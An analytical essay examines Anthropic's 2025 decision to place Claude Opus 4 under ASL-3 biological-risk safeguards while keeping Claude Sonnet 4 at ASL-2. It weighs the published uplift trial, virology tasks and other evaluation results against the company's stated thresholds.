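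A narrower version of the easy-call argument is still defensible. Each company applied its own threshold and tests, so OpenAI and Google may have followed their rules as faithfully as Anthropic followed its own. Anthropic's rule required it to prove a model safe, and its filters were ready to use, so it may have had little left to decide in May 2025. In that case, any credit belongs mainly to its earlier decisions to write a rule that required it to act when in doubt and to start building the safeguards before it needed them.

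By about August 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI had changed their positions and were also saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*. The post found that OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, had published reasonable plans and decent evidence that their filters were robust, though neither had made a complete case for safety. It also found that DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about how its filters worked and that xAI's claims seemed dubious.

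Three competitors followed within about three months, which suggests that large developers could take this step without great difficulty once they decided to. This also somewhat supports the marketing argument, because a company could evidently announce safeguards without giving outsiders much reason to believe in them.

### Where the readings make different predictions

The three explanations can overlap. Anthropic's researchers may have been worried while its publicists were pleased, and the safeguards may have been ready in time because someone had been worried a year earlier. Launch-day publicity and sincere employees are compatible with all three explanations, which conflict on more specific questions of fact.

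| Question | If it was caution | If it was marketing | If it was an easy call |
|---|---|---|---|
| How worrying were the tests on Opus 4? | Enough to leave serious doubt | Not very, and Anthropic played them up | Ambiguous, like those of other leading models |
| Did Sonnet 4 differ enough to justify weaker safeguards? | Yes, on the tests that matter most | Only enough to make the flagship look special | Perhaps not, but protecting it would have affected more customers |
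| Could such a model help a novice do great harm? | Possibly, and later evidence keeps the possibility open | Probably not, and Anthropic had reason to know it | Uncertain, but protection was cheap either way |
| How well do the filters and the weight security work? | Well enough to hinder a serious attacker | Well enough to announce | Well enough to satisfy the policy |
| What did the protections cost? | A noticeable amount, which Anthropic accepted | Less than the publicity was worth | Very little |
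| What did Anthropic do with them later? | Adjusted them as the evidence changed | Lost interest once the attention faded | Kept them for as long as they stayed cheap |

The questions about cost and later conduct should be the most useful, because Anthropic controlled the tests and the wording of the announcement but had much less control over how customers and competitors would respond. Keeping the protections would no longer be an easy call if the filters became a burden or rivals gained by doing without them.

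## Could the dangerous capability be ruled out for Claude Opus 4?

When Anthropic released Opus 4, it published results from seven kinds of biology test relevant to the CBRN-3 threshold. On some tests the model reached a level the company had set in advance as worrying, and on others it fell far short. The most important result was slightly on the safe side of a limit, but the trial was too small to show whether the true value was too.

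### What Anthropic tested and what it left to others

Anthropic ran no tests of its own for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It relied on the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute, both government bodies, for analysis of chemical risks because it had prioritized biology. Since February 2024, it has worked on radiological and nuclear risks with the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy. That agency gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, and Anthropic publishes none of the results. The two AI institutes also tested Opus 4 before its release, but Anthropic did not include their findings in the system card.

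These gaps did little to weaken the decision on Opus 4. CBRN-3 covers all four kinds of weapon, so serious doubt about biology was enough to stop Anthropic from ruling the capability out. Missing tests are a bigger problem when a company clears a model, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4, because readers have to trust the company's judgment about the areas it didn't test.

Anthropic tested several snapshots of the model, copies saved at different points in training. Some did better in biology, others at hacking or working autonomously. The company's internal report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer gave the best score any snapshot had achieved, whereas the published scores mostly describe the final model. Anthropic also withheld some thresholds and results from the public as too sensitive. The people who made the decision therefore saw results at least as worrying as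 the published ones.

| Test | Level fixed in advance | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control group's score; significant added risk from 5 times, or from a "raw uplift" of 0.8 | 2.53 times |
| Red-teaming by Deloitte | None; experts wrote a report | Substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but critical errors |
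| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the capability out; above 80% rules it in | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 50% rules the capability out; above 80% rules it in | 72% |
| Virology multiple-choice test | 22.1%, the average for human experts | Above the experts |
| 33 questions on weapons knowledge | As good as experts, or better, on 27 | Better than experts on 17 |
| Evading DNA-synthesis screening | A workable design for at least one pathogen that gets past several screening methods | No such design |
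| LAB-Bench (four tasks) | Human level on all four | Human level or better on three |

### The planning trial

Anthropic came closest to measuring the capability directly in a trial with human participants, who came through SepalAI and Mercor, two companies that supply contractors for AI work. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. Other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards, which they could use with extended thinking and research tools, but nobody coached them in using it. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

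Few developers run such trials. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared seven developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI and Meta had run text-based trials on earlier models, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI.

The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%. The uplift, which is the second average divided by the first, was 2.53 on Anthropic's unrounded figures. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, so Opus 4 passed if the result is taken at face value. With a control score of 25%, an uplift of 2.8 would mean an average score of 70%, seven points higher than the group with Opus 4 scored.

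But the trial could not distinguish 2.53 from 2.8. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been exactly 2.8. That would have happened if one of the group's nine participants had scored about 22 points lower.

A fuller calculation depends on what the ± figures represent, which Anthropic did not specify. If 13 points is the standard deviation (the typical spread between individual participants) and each group had nine members, the 95% range for the uplift is about 1.8 to 3.6. If 13 points is instead the uncertainty in each group's average, the range is much wider. The limit of 2.8 is well inside the range in both cases.

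Even so, the model almost certainly helped people write better plans. Taking the ± figures as they stand, the control group's range is 12% to 38% and the Opus 4 group's is 50% to 76%, so the two do not overlap. It is uncertain whether the model helped by more than Anthropic had decided to accept.

The scoring adds further uncertainty. In February, Anthropic reported an uplift of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Contractors from Sepal scored 24% without the model and 50% with it, while Anthropic employees scored 27% and 57%. In May, Anthropic reported an uplift of 1.53 for the same model, using an updated rubric from Deloitte. The change of rubric lowered the result by 0.57, about twice the distance between Opus 4 and the limit. If the old rubric would have raised Opus 4's uplift in the same proportion, the figure would have been about 3.5, well over the limit. Outsiders cannot test this hypothetical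 because Anthropic has not published the rubric.

### A danger line that no score could reach

The upper threshold may have been impossible to reach. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, but five times the 25% baseline is 125%. As Ho and Berg pointed out, this makes sense only if scores can go above 100%, and Anthropic did not give the range. If the maximum is 100%, the uplift could not have exceeded 4, even if every participant had written a perfect plan.

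The number's origin probably explains this. In February Anthropic had said that both limits, 2.8 and 5, came from an analysis of what a "real-world" trial would have to show. If 2% of unaided novices succeeded in that trial, a model could raise the rate fivefold to 10%. Anthropic then applied the same limits to its written exercise, in which people without a model already earned a quarter of the marks.

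Anthropic described this as conservative, because writing a plan is a much weaker test than carrying one out. That is reasonable for the lower limit of 70%. But the maximum score has the opposite effect, because it limits the uplift a very good model can show. A more dangerous model could score at most 30 points above the lower limit.

The alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, makes more sense if it refers to an average score of 80% in the group with the model. Before the earlier trial, Anthropic had registered that average as a sign of ASL-3 capabilities, and a score below 50% as a sign that people had got several key steps wrong. On this reading, the threshold corresponds to an uplift of 80 ÷ 25, or 3.2, which a model could reach. Opus 4 was 17 points short of the 80%.

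Ho and Berg suggested another possible definition, which is the gain divided by the score with the model:

raw uplift = (score with the model − control score) ÷ score with the model

On this definition, however, a threshold of 0.8 is equivalent to the fivefold threshold, because 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, so it would also require a score of 125%. Subtracting the control score from the score with the model also sets an impossible threshold, since a gain of 80 points from 25% would require 105%. Only the average score that Anthropic registered for the earlier trial gives an achievable danger threshold, and by that measure 63% was inconclusive. It was too high to suggest that people were getting several key steps wrong and too low to show ASL-3 capabilities.

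Every participant also made at least one critical failure, with or without Claude, so on a strict view the model had enabled nobody to produce a workable plan. In September 2025 Anthropic added that the groups with Claude 4 models, especially the one with Opus 4, had made substantially fewer such failures than the control group. The difference matters because the participants had two days, while the attacker in Anthropic's policy has up to a year. Someone with one serious mistake left is more likely to find and correct it in that time than someone with several.

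### What the other tests added

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days in long conversations with the ordinary version of the model and a helpful-only one, testing how far they could help an adversary with difficult problems in weapons development. Anthropic set no numerical threshold and asked for a report on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. The testers noted substantially more risk in certain parts of the process, but outside testers found that the model still performed poorly in other key parts. Anthropic's published summary contains no overall answer to the question it asked Deloitte.

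In February, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made critical errors "that would have prevented real-world success". In May, it wrote that the new models' errors would have prevented success "for many actors". The change in wording may be significant because it leaves open the possibility that some people might have succeeded despite the errors.

The two long virology tasks produced the most worrying scores. Anthropic developed them with Deloitte, SecureBio and the contractor Signature Science. The model acts as an agent and must use software tools over many steps to complete realistic stages of acquiring a pathogen. Each task combines workflow design with laboratory protocols, and the model fully succeeds only if it gets every subtask right. Anthropic has to investigate further if the score is between 50% and 80%.

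Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task and 72% on the second. By the plain wording of Anthropic's threshold, one of these results ruled the capability in. Anthropic did not draw that conclusion and wrote only that the two results increased its level of concern.

Anthropic had decent reasons for this restraint. The 83% score barely passed the threshold and was the best of five attempts, whereas Anthropic's general description of a rule-in evaluation calls for consistent, reliable performance. The improvement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet also came mainly from the design part of the tasks, not from the laboratory protocols, and the other task stayed in the middle zone. Even so, a threshold that a company sets in advance is less useful if the company can decide, after a model crosses it, that the result doesn't count.

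A score in the middle zone had not been enough to trigger ASL-3 before. In February, Anthropic used a single task of this kind, with 13 subtasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% on it. Anthropic concluded that this result alone could not rule ASL-3 in or out, and released the model under ASL-2.

Opus 4 outscored human experts on SecureBio's virology multiple-choice test, the one on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, but this was weak evidence about whether it had crossed the capability threshold. The questions combine text and images, and a model has to select every correct statement and no incorrect one. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas. Anthropic used that average as its threshold for the test, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed it and had still been released under ASL-2.

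Anthropic therefore called the test saturated. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the highest-scoring model at the time, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%, which left plenty of room for improvement. The disagreement is partly about what "saturated" means. Anthropic could no longer use the test to rule out the dangerous capability in a new Claude model, because its predecessor had already beaten the experts, but the test could still measure how quickly models were improving.

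The results from the 33 questions on weapons knowledge gave the opposite impression. Deloitte staff wrote the questions, and in summer 2024 Anthropic collected answers from novices with STEM degrees, people with degrees in the relevant fields, and experts with relevant PhDs. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 questions, ten short of the threshold. Anthropic reported a score of 18 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so Opus 4 seemed slightly worse despite being newer and generally stronger.

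That drop is probably not meaningful. In February Anthropic had reported the earlier model's score as 17, the same as Opus 4's. People marked the answers by hand, and Anthropic considered the scores unreliable. But a shortfall of ten questions is too large to be explained by inconsistent marking, so this test was evidence that the model's knowledge of weapons had gaps.

SecureBio's test on DNA screening also supported the view that Opus 4 was safe. Companies that synthesise DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, and the test measures whether a model can produce a workable design that would evade this screening. SecureBio used ten pathogens, and success with any one would have reached the threshold. The Claude models sometimes produced designs that were workable and sometimes designs that would evade screening, but never one that did both. Anthropic had also defined what would count as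 close to the threshold, but it did not say whether Opus 4 had come that close.

The last test consisted of four tasks from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse. Opus 4 matched or beat human performance at understanding protocols, manipulating DNA sequences and working through cloning procedures. It was well below human level at interpreting figures, so it missed the threshold, which required success on all four tasks. Opus 4 took the test without search or bioinformatics tools, which a real user might have.

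The near miss is weak evidence. Anthropic had said in February that it no longer considered LAB-Bench valid for ruling out ASL-3. Ho and Berg were sceptical of the benchmark for a different reason. Its protocol section asks a model to find errors that the test's designers inserted into published procedures, but a real attacker could read the correct version.

### From mixed results to "cannot rule out"

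Anthropic could not simply count passes and failures, because none of the seven kinds of test could fully establish that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. A low score would establish safety only if the test measured something that an attacker needs and cannot get elsewhere, and a high score would establish danger only if the tested skill were enough by itself to make a significant difference.

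Failure to interpret figures is weak evidence of safety, because a person with a science degree can often interpret them without help. Failure to evade DNA screening is better evidence, because screening is a real obstacle, but it is only one step. Success on the multiple-choice test is weak evidence of danger, because answering a question about a laboratory problem is much easier than solving the problem at a bench. The planning trial avoids some of these difficulties because it covers the whole process, but it had few participants and involved no laboratory work.

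The policy required Anthropic to show that the model was safe, so it needed "strong evidence that the model does not have the requisite skills". The low knowledge score and the failed DNA designs could support that conclusion, but they could not outweigh a score of 83% on a virology task.

Anthropic's policy also required a margin for improvements in the model's capabilities after the tests. Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold without surprising advances in techniques such as prompting, fine-tuning and giving a model better tools. It included this margin partly because someone might modify or steal the model in the following months. The margin is the best justification for Anthropic's verdict on the planning trial. An increase of about 11% would have taken Opus 4 from 2.53 to the limit, and a few months of better prompting could plausibly have produced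 that.

The size of the margin was still a matter of judgement. Anthropic wrote that the result was "sufficiently close" to prevent it from ruling out ASL-3, but it had not said in advance how close a result had to be. It had accepted an uplift of 2.1 and a virology score of 69.7% in February, but not an uplift of 2.53 with virology scores of 83% and 72% in May. The company has published no formula for drawing the line between these results, and no rule for weighing a bad result on one test against a good result on another.

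Two other inputs also involved judgement. Anthropic used a probabilistic model, which it did not publish in the system card, to estimate how uplift on a test might translate into uplift in the real world. It also gave weight to outside testers' impression that Opus 4 was different in kind from earlier models. Testers can notice things that a rubric misses, but nobody can check their impressions against a threshold.

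Ho and Berg complained that outsiders mostly had to take such evaluations on trust, partly because Anthropic had not explained where its uplift thresholds came from. They accepted that some secrecy might keep dangerous information from spreading, but thought this did not justify omitting the range of possible scores. They still concluded that Anthropic was largely justified. They thought the tests made it plausible that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, though without strong evidence, and left too much uncertainty to rule it out.

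The record suggests that Anthropic did not exaggerate its evidence to advertise the model. It could have announced that Opus 4 had crossed a rule-in threshold on a virology task, which would have made a much better headline than "cannot rule out". Instead it played that result down and published the unimpressive knowledge score beside it. A company that wanted to avoid the safeguards could have pointed out from the same record that 2.53 is less than 2.8.

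It is less clear whether other companies' models would have produced equally ambiguous results. Ho and Berg considered OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but nobody had published a result for it on Anthropic's planning trial. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 and four for o3 and o4-mini, and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had given no clear risk thresholds for individual tests. Without a threshold, no test result can be shown to exceed it. Anthropic had an awkward result to explain partly because it had tested more extensively and written down beforehand which results would worry it.

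### Why Anthropic excluded ASL-4

Anthropic also had to confirm that Opus 4 was far from CBRN-4, the threshold for helping state weapons programmes. The company relied on three kinds of biology test and found that Opus 4 had not improved much over Claude 3.7 Sonnet on any of them.

SecureBio supplied questions about the creative engineering of harmless organisms. Opus 4's average score of 0.45 ± 0.08 was not clearly different from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.41 ± 0.1. The test had no fixed passing score, and SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score only about 10%. Anthropic treated the result as weak evidence and warned that comparing each model only with the previous one could miss a gradual move across an important threshold.

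Opus 4's score rose from 0.45 to 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each question instead of the average. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which answer was right. That is a sensible argument, but Anthropic had reported the virology tasks on the more generous basis of five attempts. It therefore used a more alarming measure to decide about ASL-3 than to decide about ASL-4.

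A second set of tests, developed with the company Faculty, had six computational biology tasks. Every Claude model scored clearly below the threshold used to rule out the capability on four of them. On one of the other two, half of the two new models' answers scored above it. Anthropic partly discounted the high scores because the models could find or remember published answers instead of doing the analysis. Finally, a bioengineering and biosecurity specialist spent two days with helpful-only versions of Opus 4. The specialist found some uplift in at least one area but no overall advance on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and judged that the model was unlikely to give experts seriously concerning help.

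Anthropic also tested Opus 4 against its thresholds for automating AI research. The model solved an average of 16.6 out of 42 difficult software problems, short of the threshold of more than half. It crossed the threshold on a separate programming task that served as an early warning. But all the Anthropic researchers who answered an internal survey agreed that the model could not do the job of an entry-level colleague.

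The case against ASL-4 therefore rested on a comparison with an earlier model and one specialist's judgement, and its published evidence on weapons was again entirely biological. That is little evidence for a rule-out, which has to be a positive claim of safety. It is still more convincing than a similar claim about ASL-3 would have been, because the ASL-4 capability was much more demanding and the tests showed little progress towards it.

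### What would have settled the question

To show clearly that Opus 4 was safely below CBRN-3, Anthropic would have needed scores under 50% on both virology tasks and an uplift well below 2.8. A larger trial alone would not have helped much. If the averages had stayed the same and 13 points was the spread between participants, each group would have needed about 120 people, instead of 8 to 10, to bring the top of the 95% range below 2.8. Even then, an uplift of 2.53 would have left almost no margin for later improvements to the model.

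To conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed an average score of at least 80% in the planning trial, plans without critical failures from some participants, and scores above 80% on both virology tasks. A plain statement from Deloitte that releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk would also have supported that conclusion.

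None of the tests measured whether a novice could do the laboratory work, so written plans could not have completely settled the matter either way. Anthropic acknowledged that experts disagreed about how much of an obstacle practical skill is. The most direct evidence would come from a trial in which novices attempt realistic but harmless laboratory tasks, some with a model and some without. Anthropic had funded longer studies of laboratory skill by the time it released Opus 4, but it had to decide before the studies could resolve the question.

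## Why Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at the lower level

Uncertainty was enough to justify ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic had planned to apply them even if the tests cleared the model. The test results mattered much more for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under ASL-2. The company's policy allowed that only if it could show that the model was sufficiently far below the CBRN-3 threshold.

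### How Sonnet 4 compared with the other models

Anthropic ran the same biology tests on both new models. On the planning trial and the long virology tasks, Sonnet 4 improved on its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by much less than Opus 4 did.

| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in the planning trial | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Long virology task 1 | Lower than Sonnet 4 | 55% | 83% |
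| Long virology task 2 | Lower than Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 72% |
| Deloitte's red-teaming | No need for ASL-3 | Similar to 3.7 Sonnet | Substantially more risk in some parts of the process |
| Weapons-knowledge questions answered better than experts | 18 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Creative biology | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

Anthropic argued that Sonnet 4's gains were modest and left it below the level of concern. Deloitte's testers noticed some improvement in parts of the process, but not enough to increase harm. The published summary for Opus 4 contains no verdict this clear.

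The planning trial gives the best numerical support for treating the two models differently. Participants with Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11% on average, against 25% ± 13% for the control group. That is a gain of 17 points, and a gain of 45 was needed to reach Anthropic's limit of 2.8 times the control score. If each group had nine members and the ± figures describe the spread between them, the 95% range for Sonnet 4's uplift is about 1.2 to 2.5 times the control score. The whole range is under the limit, which was not true of Opus 4's. If the ± figures instead describe the uncertainty in each average, both models' ranges include 2.8.

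The two models performed similarly on several other tests. Both beat the experts on the same number of weapons-knowledge questions, and neither produced a workable DNA design that would evade screening. These results are mildly reassuring, but equally for both models, so they cannot explain why Anthropic treated the two differently. The models' margins of error also overlap on the creative biology test, which Anthropic used for the higher ASL-4 threshold.

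On SecureBio's virology multiple-choice test, Sonnet 4 did slightly worse than 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, from October 2025, lists Sonnet 4's score as 36%, five points below Opus 4 but well above the expert virologists' average of 22.1%.

The models were also close in general programming. Sonnet 4 solved an average of 15.4 out of 42 difficult software problems and Opus 4 solved 16.6, while 3.7 Sonnet had solved fewer than 10. The case for different safeguards therefore rested on biology, mainly the planning trial, the virology tasks and Deloitte's judgement.

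### Two scores in the middle zone

The virology tasks are the weakest part of Anthropic's case. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on them. Anthropic rules the dangerous capability out below 50% and in above 80%, and it has to investigate further when a score falls between the two. On the second task, Opus 4 scored only 8.5 points higher than Sonnet 4, in the same range.

Anthropic wrote only that it believed Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold". This is true, but it is the wrong threshold. Releasing a model under ASL-2 requires a company to show that the capability is absent, and a score below 80% does not show that.

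Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in September 2025, explains that when a model crosses a rule-out threshold, the test can no longer rule out the dangerous capability, but this does not mean the model has it. Sonnet 4's virology scores were therefore not proof of danger, but neither task could help clear the model. By the same reasoning, the multiple-choice test could not either.

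Anthropic may also have scored the first task more strictly in May than in February. In February, it reported that 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% on a task developed with SecureBio and Deloitte, which appears to be the same one. In May, it reported that Sonnet 4 had improved on 3.7 Sonnet, yet gave Sonnet 4 only 55%. These results are consistent only if Anthropic had changed the task or the scoring. Under the February scoring, Sonnet 4 would presumably have scored above 70%, which is still in the middle zone but much closer to the top.

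In October, Anthropic changed Sonnet 4's listed scores again, to 60% and 58%, without explaining the difference. Both were still in the middle zone. It also published separate scores for the two parts of each task. On the first task, Sonnet 4 scored 0.70 for design and 0.86 for laboratory protocols. Opus 4.1, an August 2025 update of Opus 4, scored 0.99 and 0.85.

The overall scores closely match the product of the two parts:

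0.70 × 0.86 ≈ 0.60 for Sonnet 4, and 0.99 × 0.85 ≈ 0.84 for Opus 4.1

The formula matches Anthropic's published figure of 0.85 for Opus 4.1 to within rounding. The two models were equally good at protocols and differed only in the design part. How much this difference matters depends on where a novice would need the most help, and Anthropic has kept its analysis of those obstacles confidential.

### The evaluation that was supposed to decide

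It was reasonable for Anthropic to resolve a result in the middle zone by looking at the human trial and the red-teaming. It had done the same for 3.7 Sonnet in February, and there is no sign that it invented a more lenient procedure for Sonnet 4.

The human trial was flawed, however, because participants used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic called "likely less capable" than later ones. Anthropic disclosed this in its summary of the Sonnet 4 results but not in its description of the trial, where readers would be more likely to look for it. Anthropic took a more careful approach to the second virology task, measuring the most the model could do by reporting the best score from any snapshot and using a helpful-only version for a portion that the main model had refused.

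Testing a weaker snapshot of Sonnet 4 probably did not change the outcome. The snapshot added 17 points to the control group's score, and the final version would have had to add 38 to match Opus 4. That would be a large jump between two versions of the same model, but Anthropic did not publish a measurement that rules it out.

On the first virology task, the ordinary versions of Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 scored higher than the helpful-only versions, although removing refusals should make it easier to see what a model can do. If the helpful-only versions were generally a little weaker, the planning trial may have understated the uplift from both models.

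Anthropic called the trial results "initial" and planned more analysis and testing, though it did not expect them to change its decision. The October figures come from automated tests, and Anthropic did not publish a new human trial of Sonnet 4 alongside them.

Anthropic wrote in the system card that Sonnet 4's improvements "remained below" the thresholds of concern. In an almost identical sentence in its report on the new protections, it wrote that they "did not approach" those thresholds. The stronger wording is fair for the planning trial but hard to defend for the virology tasks, where both scores had already passed the lower threshold.

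### Could anyone have ruled it out?

Ryan Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic could rule out the dangerous capability in Sonnet 4 or other models weaker than Opus 4. He asked how sure the company was that Sonnet 4 would not substantially help amateurs with a realistic attacker's resources. He considered the available evidence very weak, and pointed out that models already far outperformed virology experts on some of the best proxy tests. He was at least as doubtful about other AI companies, and acknowledged that Anthropic had explained its reasoning more openly.

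His question about resources comes from Anthropic's own rules, which require the company to show that researchers with the resources an attacker could realistically have cannot get sufficiently useful results from a model. The planning trial shows only what uncoached novices achieved in two days, and a patient attacker may be able to achieve much more.

The best argument for keeping Sonnet 4 at the lower level is that it trailed Opus 4 on nearly every test that distinguished them. On the planning trial, even Opus 4 scored slightly under the limit of 2.8, which was cautious for a trial that involved only written plans. If Opus 4 was close to the threshold, a clearly weaker model was probably below it. Deloitte's testers reached the same conclusion by a different method.

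A footnote in the policy gives this reply some further support. It allows the Responsible Scaling Officer to limit further training of a model that is "just barely below the threshold" until the ASL-3 measures are in place. Anthropic evidently expected that it might sometimes keep such a model under ASL-2. The footnote is awkward to reconcile with the requirement that a model be "sufficiently below" the threshold, but it suggests that the gap did not always have to be wide.

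The ranking gives only Sonnet 4's relative position. Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 was just under the threshold, just over it or well past it, so it could not use the gap between the two models to work out where Sonnet 4 stood relative to the threshold. A comparison with 3.7 Sonnet has a similar weakness, because 3.7 Sonnet's own virology score had not ruled out the capability.

Sonnet 4 was probably below the threshold. But under its policy, Anthropic needed strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and it published strong evidence only that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. Greenblatt's objection is convincing on this point, though he offered no evidence that Sonnet 4 was dangerous.

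### What depended on the distinction

Because Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2, its users did not encounter the new real-time filters, and Anthropic did not have to give its weights the stronger protection against theft. If Anthropic was wrong about Sonnet 4, an attacker could have avoided the safeguards on Opus 4 by using Sonnet 4 instead, which was also much cheaper.

Sonnet 4 still had the refusal training that Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* lists among the ASL-2 measures. Anthropic tested both models on tens of thousands of plainly harmful prompts covering many subjects. Sonnet 4, without the new filters, responded harmlessly to 98.99% of the prompts, and Opus 4, with the filters, to 98.76%. But these were simple, single requests, and Anthropic had built the filters to stop people who use jailbreaks and keep trying. The results show that Sonnet 4 behaved well with ordinary users,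 but they are little evidence of how it would have withstood a determined one.

Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to leave the cheaper model alone, which gives some support to the easy-call explanation. Extending the filters would have exposed more customers to false positives and added computing costs to a product that people chose partly for its price. But the test results do not look like an excuse, because Anthropic found a real difference between the models, in the direction it claimed, and published even the virology scores that were awkward for its case. There is little support here for the marketing explanation, since the flagship was the more worrying model.

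Anthropic later used its decision about Sonnet 4 as a reference point. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, its September 2025 announcement of that model, the company offered Sonnet 4 to users whose conversations the filters had interrupted, and described it as "a model that poses a lower CBRN risk". "Lower" is more defensible than "low" because the evidence was always comparative. A month later, Anthropic kept its small Haiku 4.5 model at ASL-2 largely because it scored no higher than Sonnet 4 on most of the relevant tests. Any mistake about Sonnet 4 could therefore have carried over to Haiku 4.5.

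A planning trial with the final version of Sonnet 4 would be the most direct check on the decision. An uplift close to 1.7 would confirm that the earlier snapshot was representative, while a result near 2.5 would remove most of the reason for treating the two models differently. Virology scores that stayed below 50% after testers had tried hard to raise them would supply the evidence that was missing in May. On the first task, if the protocol score remained at 0.86, Sonnet 4's design score would have to fall from 0.70 to below 0.58 to rule the capability out, or rise above 0.93 to rule it in. If better prompting or modest fine-tuning could raise the score that far, the distinction between the models would be very hard to defend.

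Proof that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold would almost certainly mean that Sonnet 4 was too, but finding that Opus 4 had crossed it would make Sonnet 4's status no clearer.

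## Was the feared risk real? Evidence from outside and after the decision

Anthropic's tests of Opus 4 covered only written and computer work, and in May 2025 nobody had good evidence on how far help with such work carries over to a laboratory. The largest trial on that question began on 26 June, five weeks after the release.

### What the written tests could show in May 2025

Research from before Opus 4 tended to support sceptics of the risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded, as a US national commission on biotechnology had in January 2024, that the language models then available to the public did not meaningfully raise the risk of a biological attack compared with internet access alone. The paper added that nobody had worked out in detail how better information leads to harm, since someone still has to produce an agent and release it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for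 CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an early Anthropic trial in which Claude 3 gave 30 experts no significant uplift.

These findings concerned weaker models. By spring 2025 the best models outscored virologists on written troubleshooting questions, and people in Anthropic's planning trial wrote much better plans with Opus 4 than without it. A sceptic could no longer rely on the results from 2023 and 2024, but could still doubt that the newer tests measured the right thing.

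Anson Ho and Arden Berg examined that doubt three weeks after the release, in their review for Epoch AI of biological risk testing at eight developers. Four of the eight (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not disclosed whether they tested their models for biological risk. At the other four, the most common tests were benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

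The three most common benchmarks were SecureBio's virology test, LAB-Bench and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Models had little room left to improve on LAB-Bench and WMDP. Ho and Berg thought the virology test was much more informative because its questions concern practical problems whose answers are not on the internet, whereas many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz. But they warned that models may score high on any such test only because it is easier than the real task.

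Most of the remaining tests were too opaque for outsiders to judge. Ho and Berg also pointed out that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra work and restrictions. They suggested that people might trust outside testers more, such as SecureBio, RAND and the UK AI Security Institute. But outside testers published results less often, and might not get access to a model before its release.

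Hardly any of the tests measured physical obstacles. Ho and Berg still found the activation largely justified, because the tests covered a decent part of the path to a weapon, models did well on that part, and nobody knew how much protection the untested obstacles gave. If the rule had required strong evidence of danger instead of evidence of safety, the same facts would have supported releasing Opus 4 under ASL-2.

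### Skilled hands and equipped laboratories

One sceptical objection is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. The most relevant kind here is physical skill, which people learn by doing experiments and watching them fail. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, said in the press article *Bio hazards* (2026) that making a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. In the same article, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has collected oral histories of cold-war weapons programmes, raised a problem specific to AI: a person who needs a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad.

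Ho and Berg thought sceptics somewhat overstated the importance of physical skill. Virologists who discuss these risks do not treat it as much more important than the other obstacles, and some tacit knowledge is not physical. For instance, a model can put into words an experienced scientist's sense of what probably went wrong.

Anthropic had some evidence of its own from a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The company saw no uplift from Claude, but both groups did surprisingly well. Anthropic later argued that tacit knowledge might therefore be less of a bottleneck than many had suggested. That is a fair reading, though the pilot was tiny and the procedures were simple. It also creates a difficulty for Anthropic, because the CBRN-3 threshold is about what a model adds, and a model adds less if novices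 can manage with search engines and videos.

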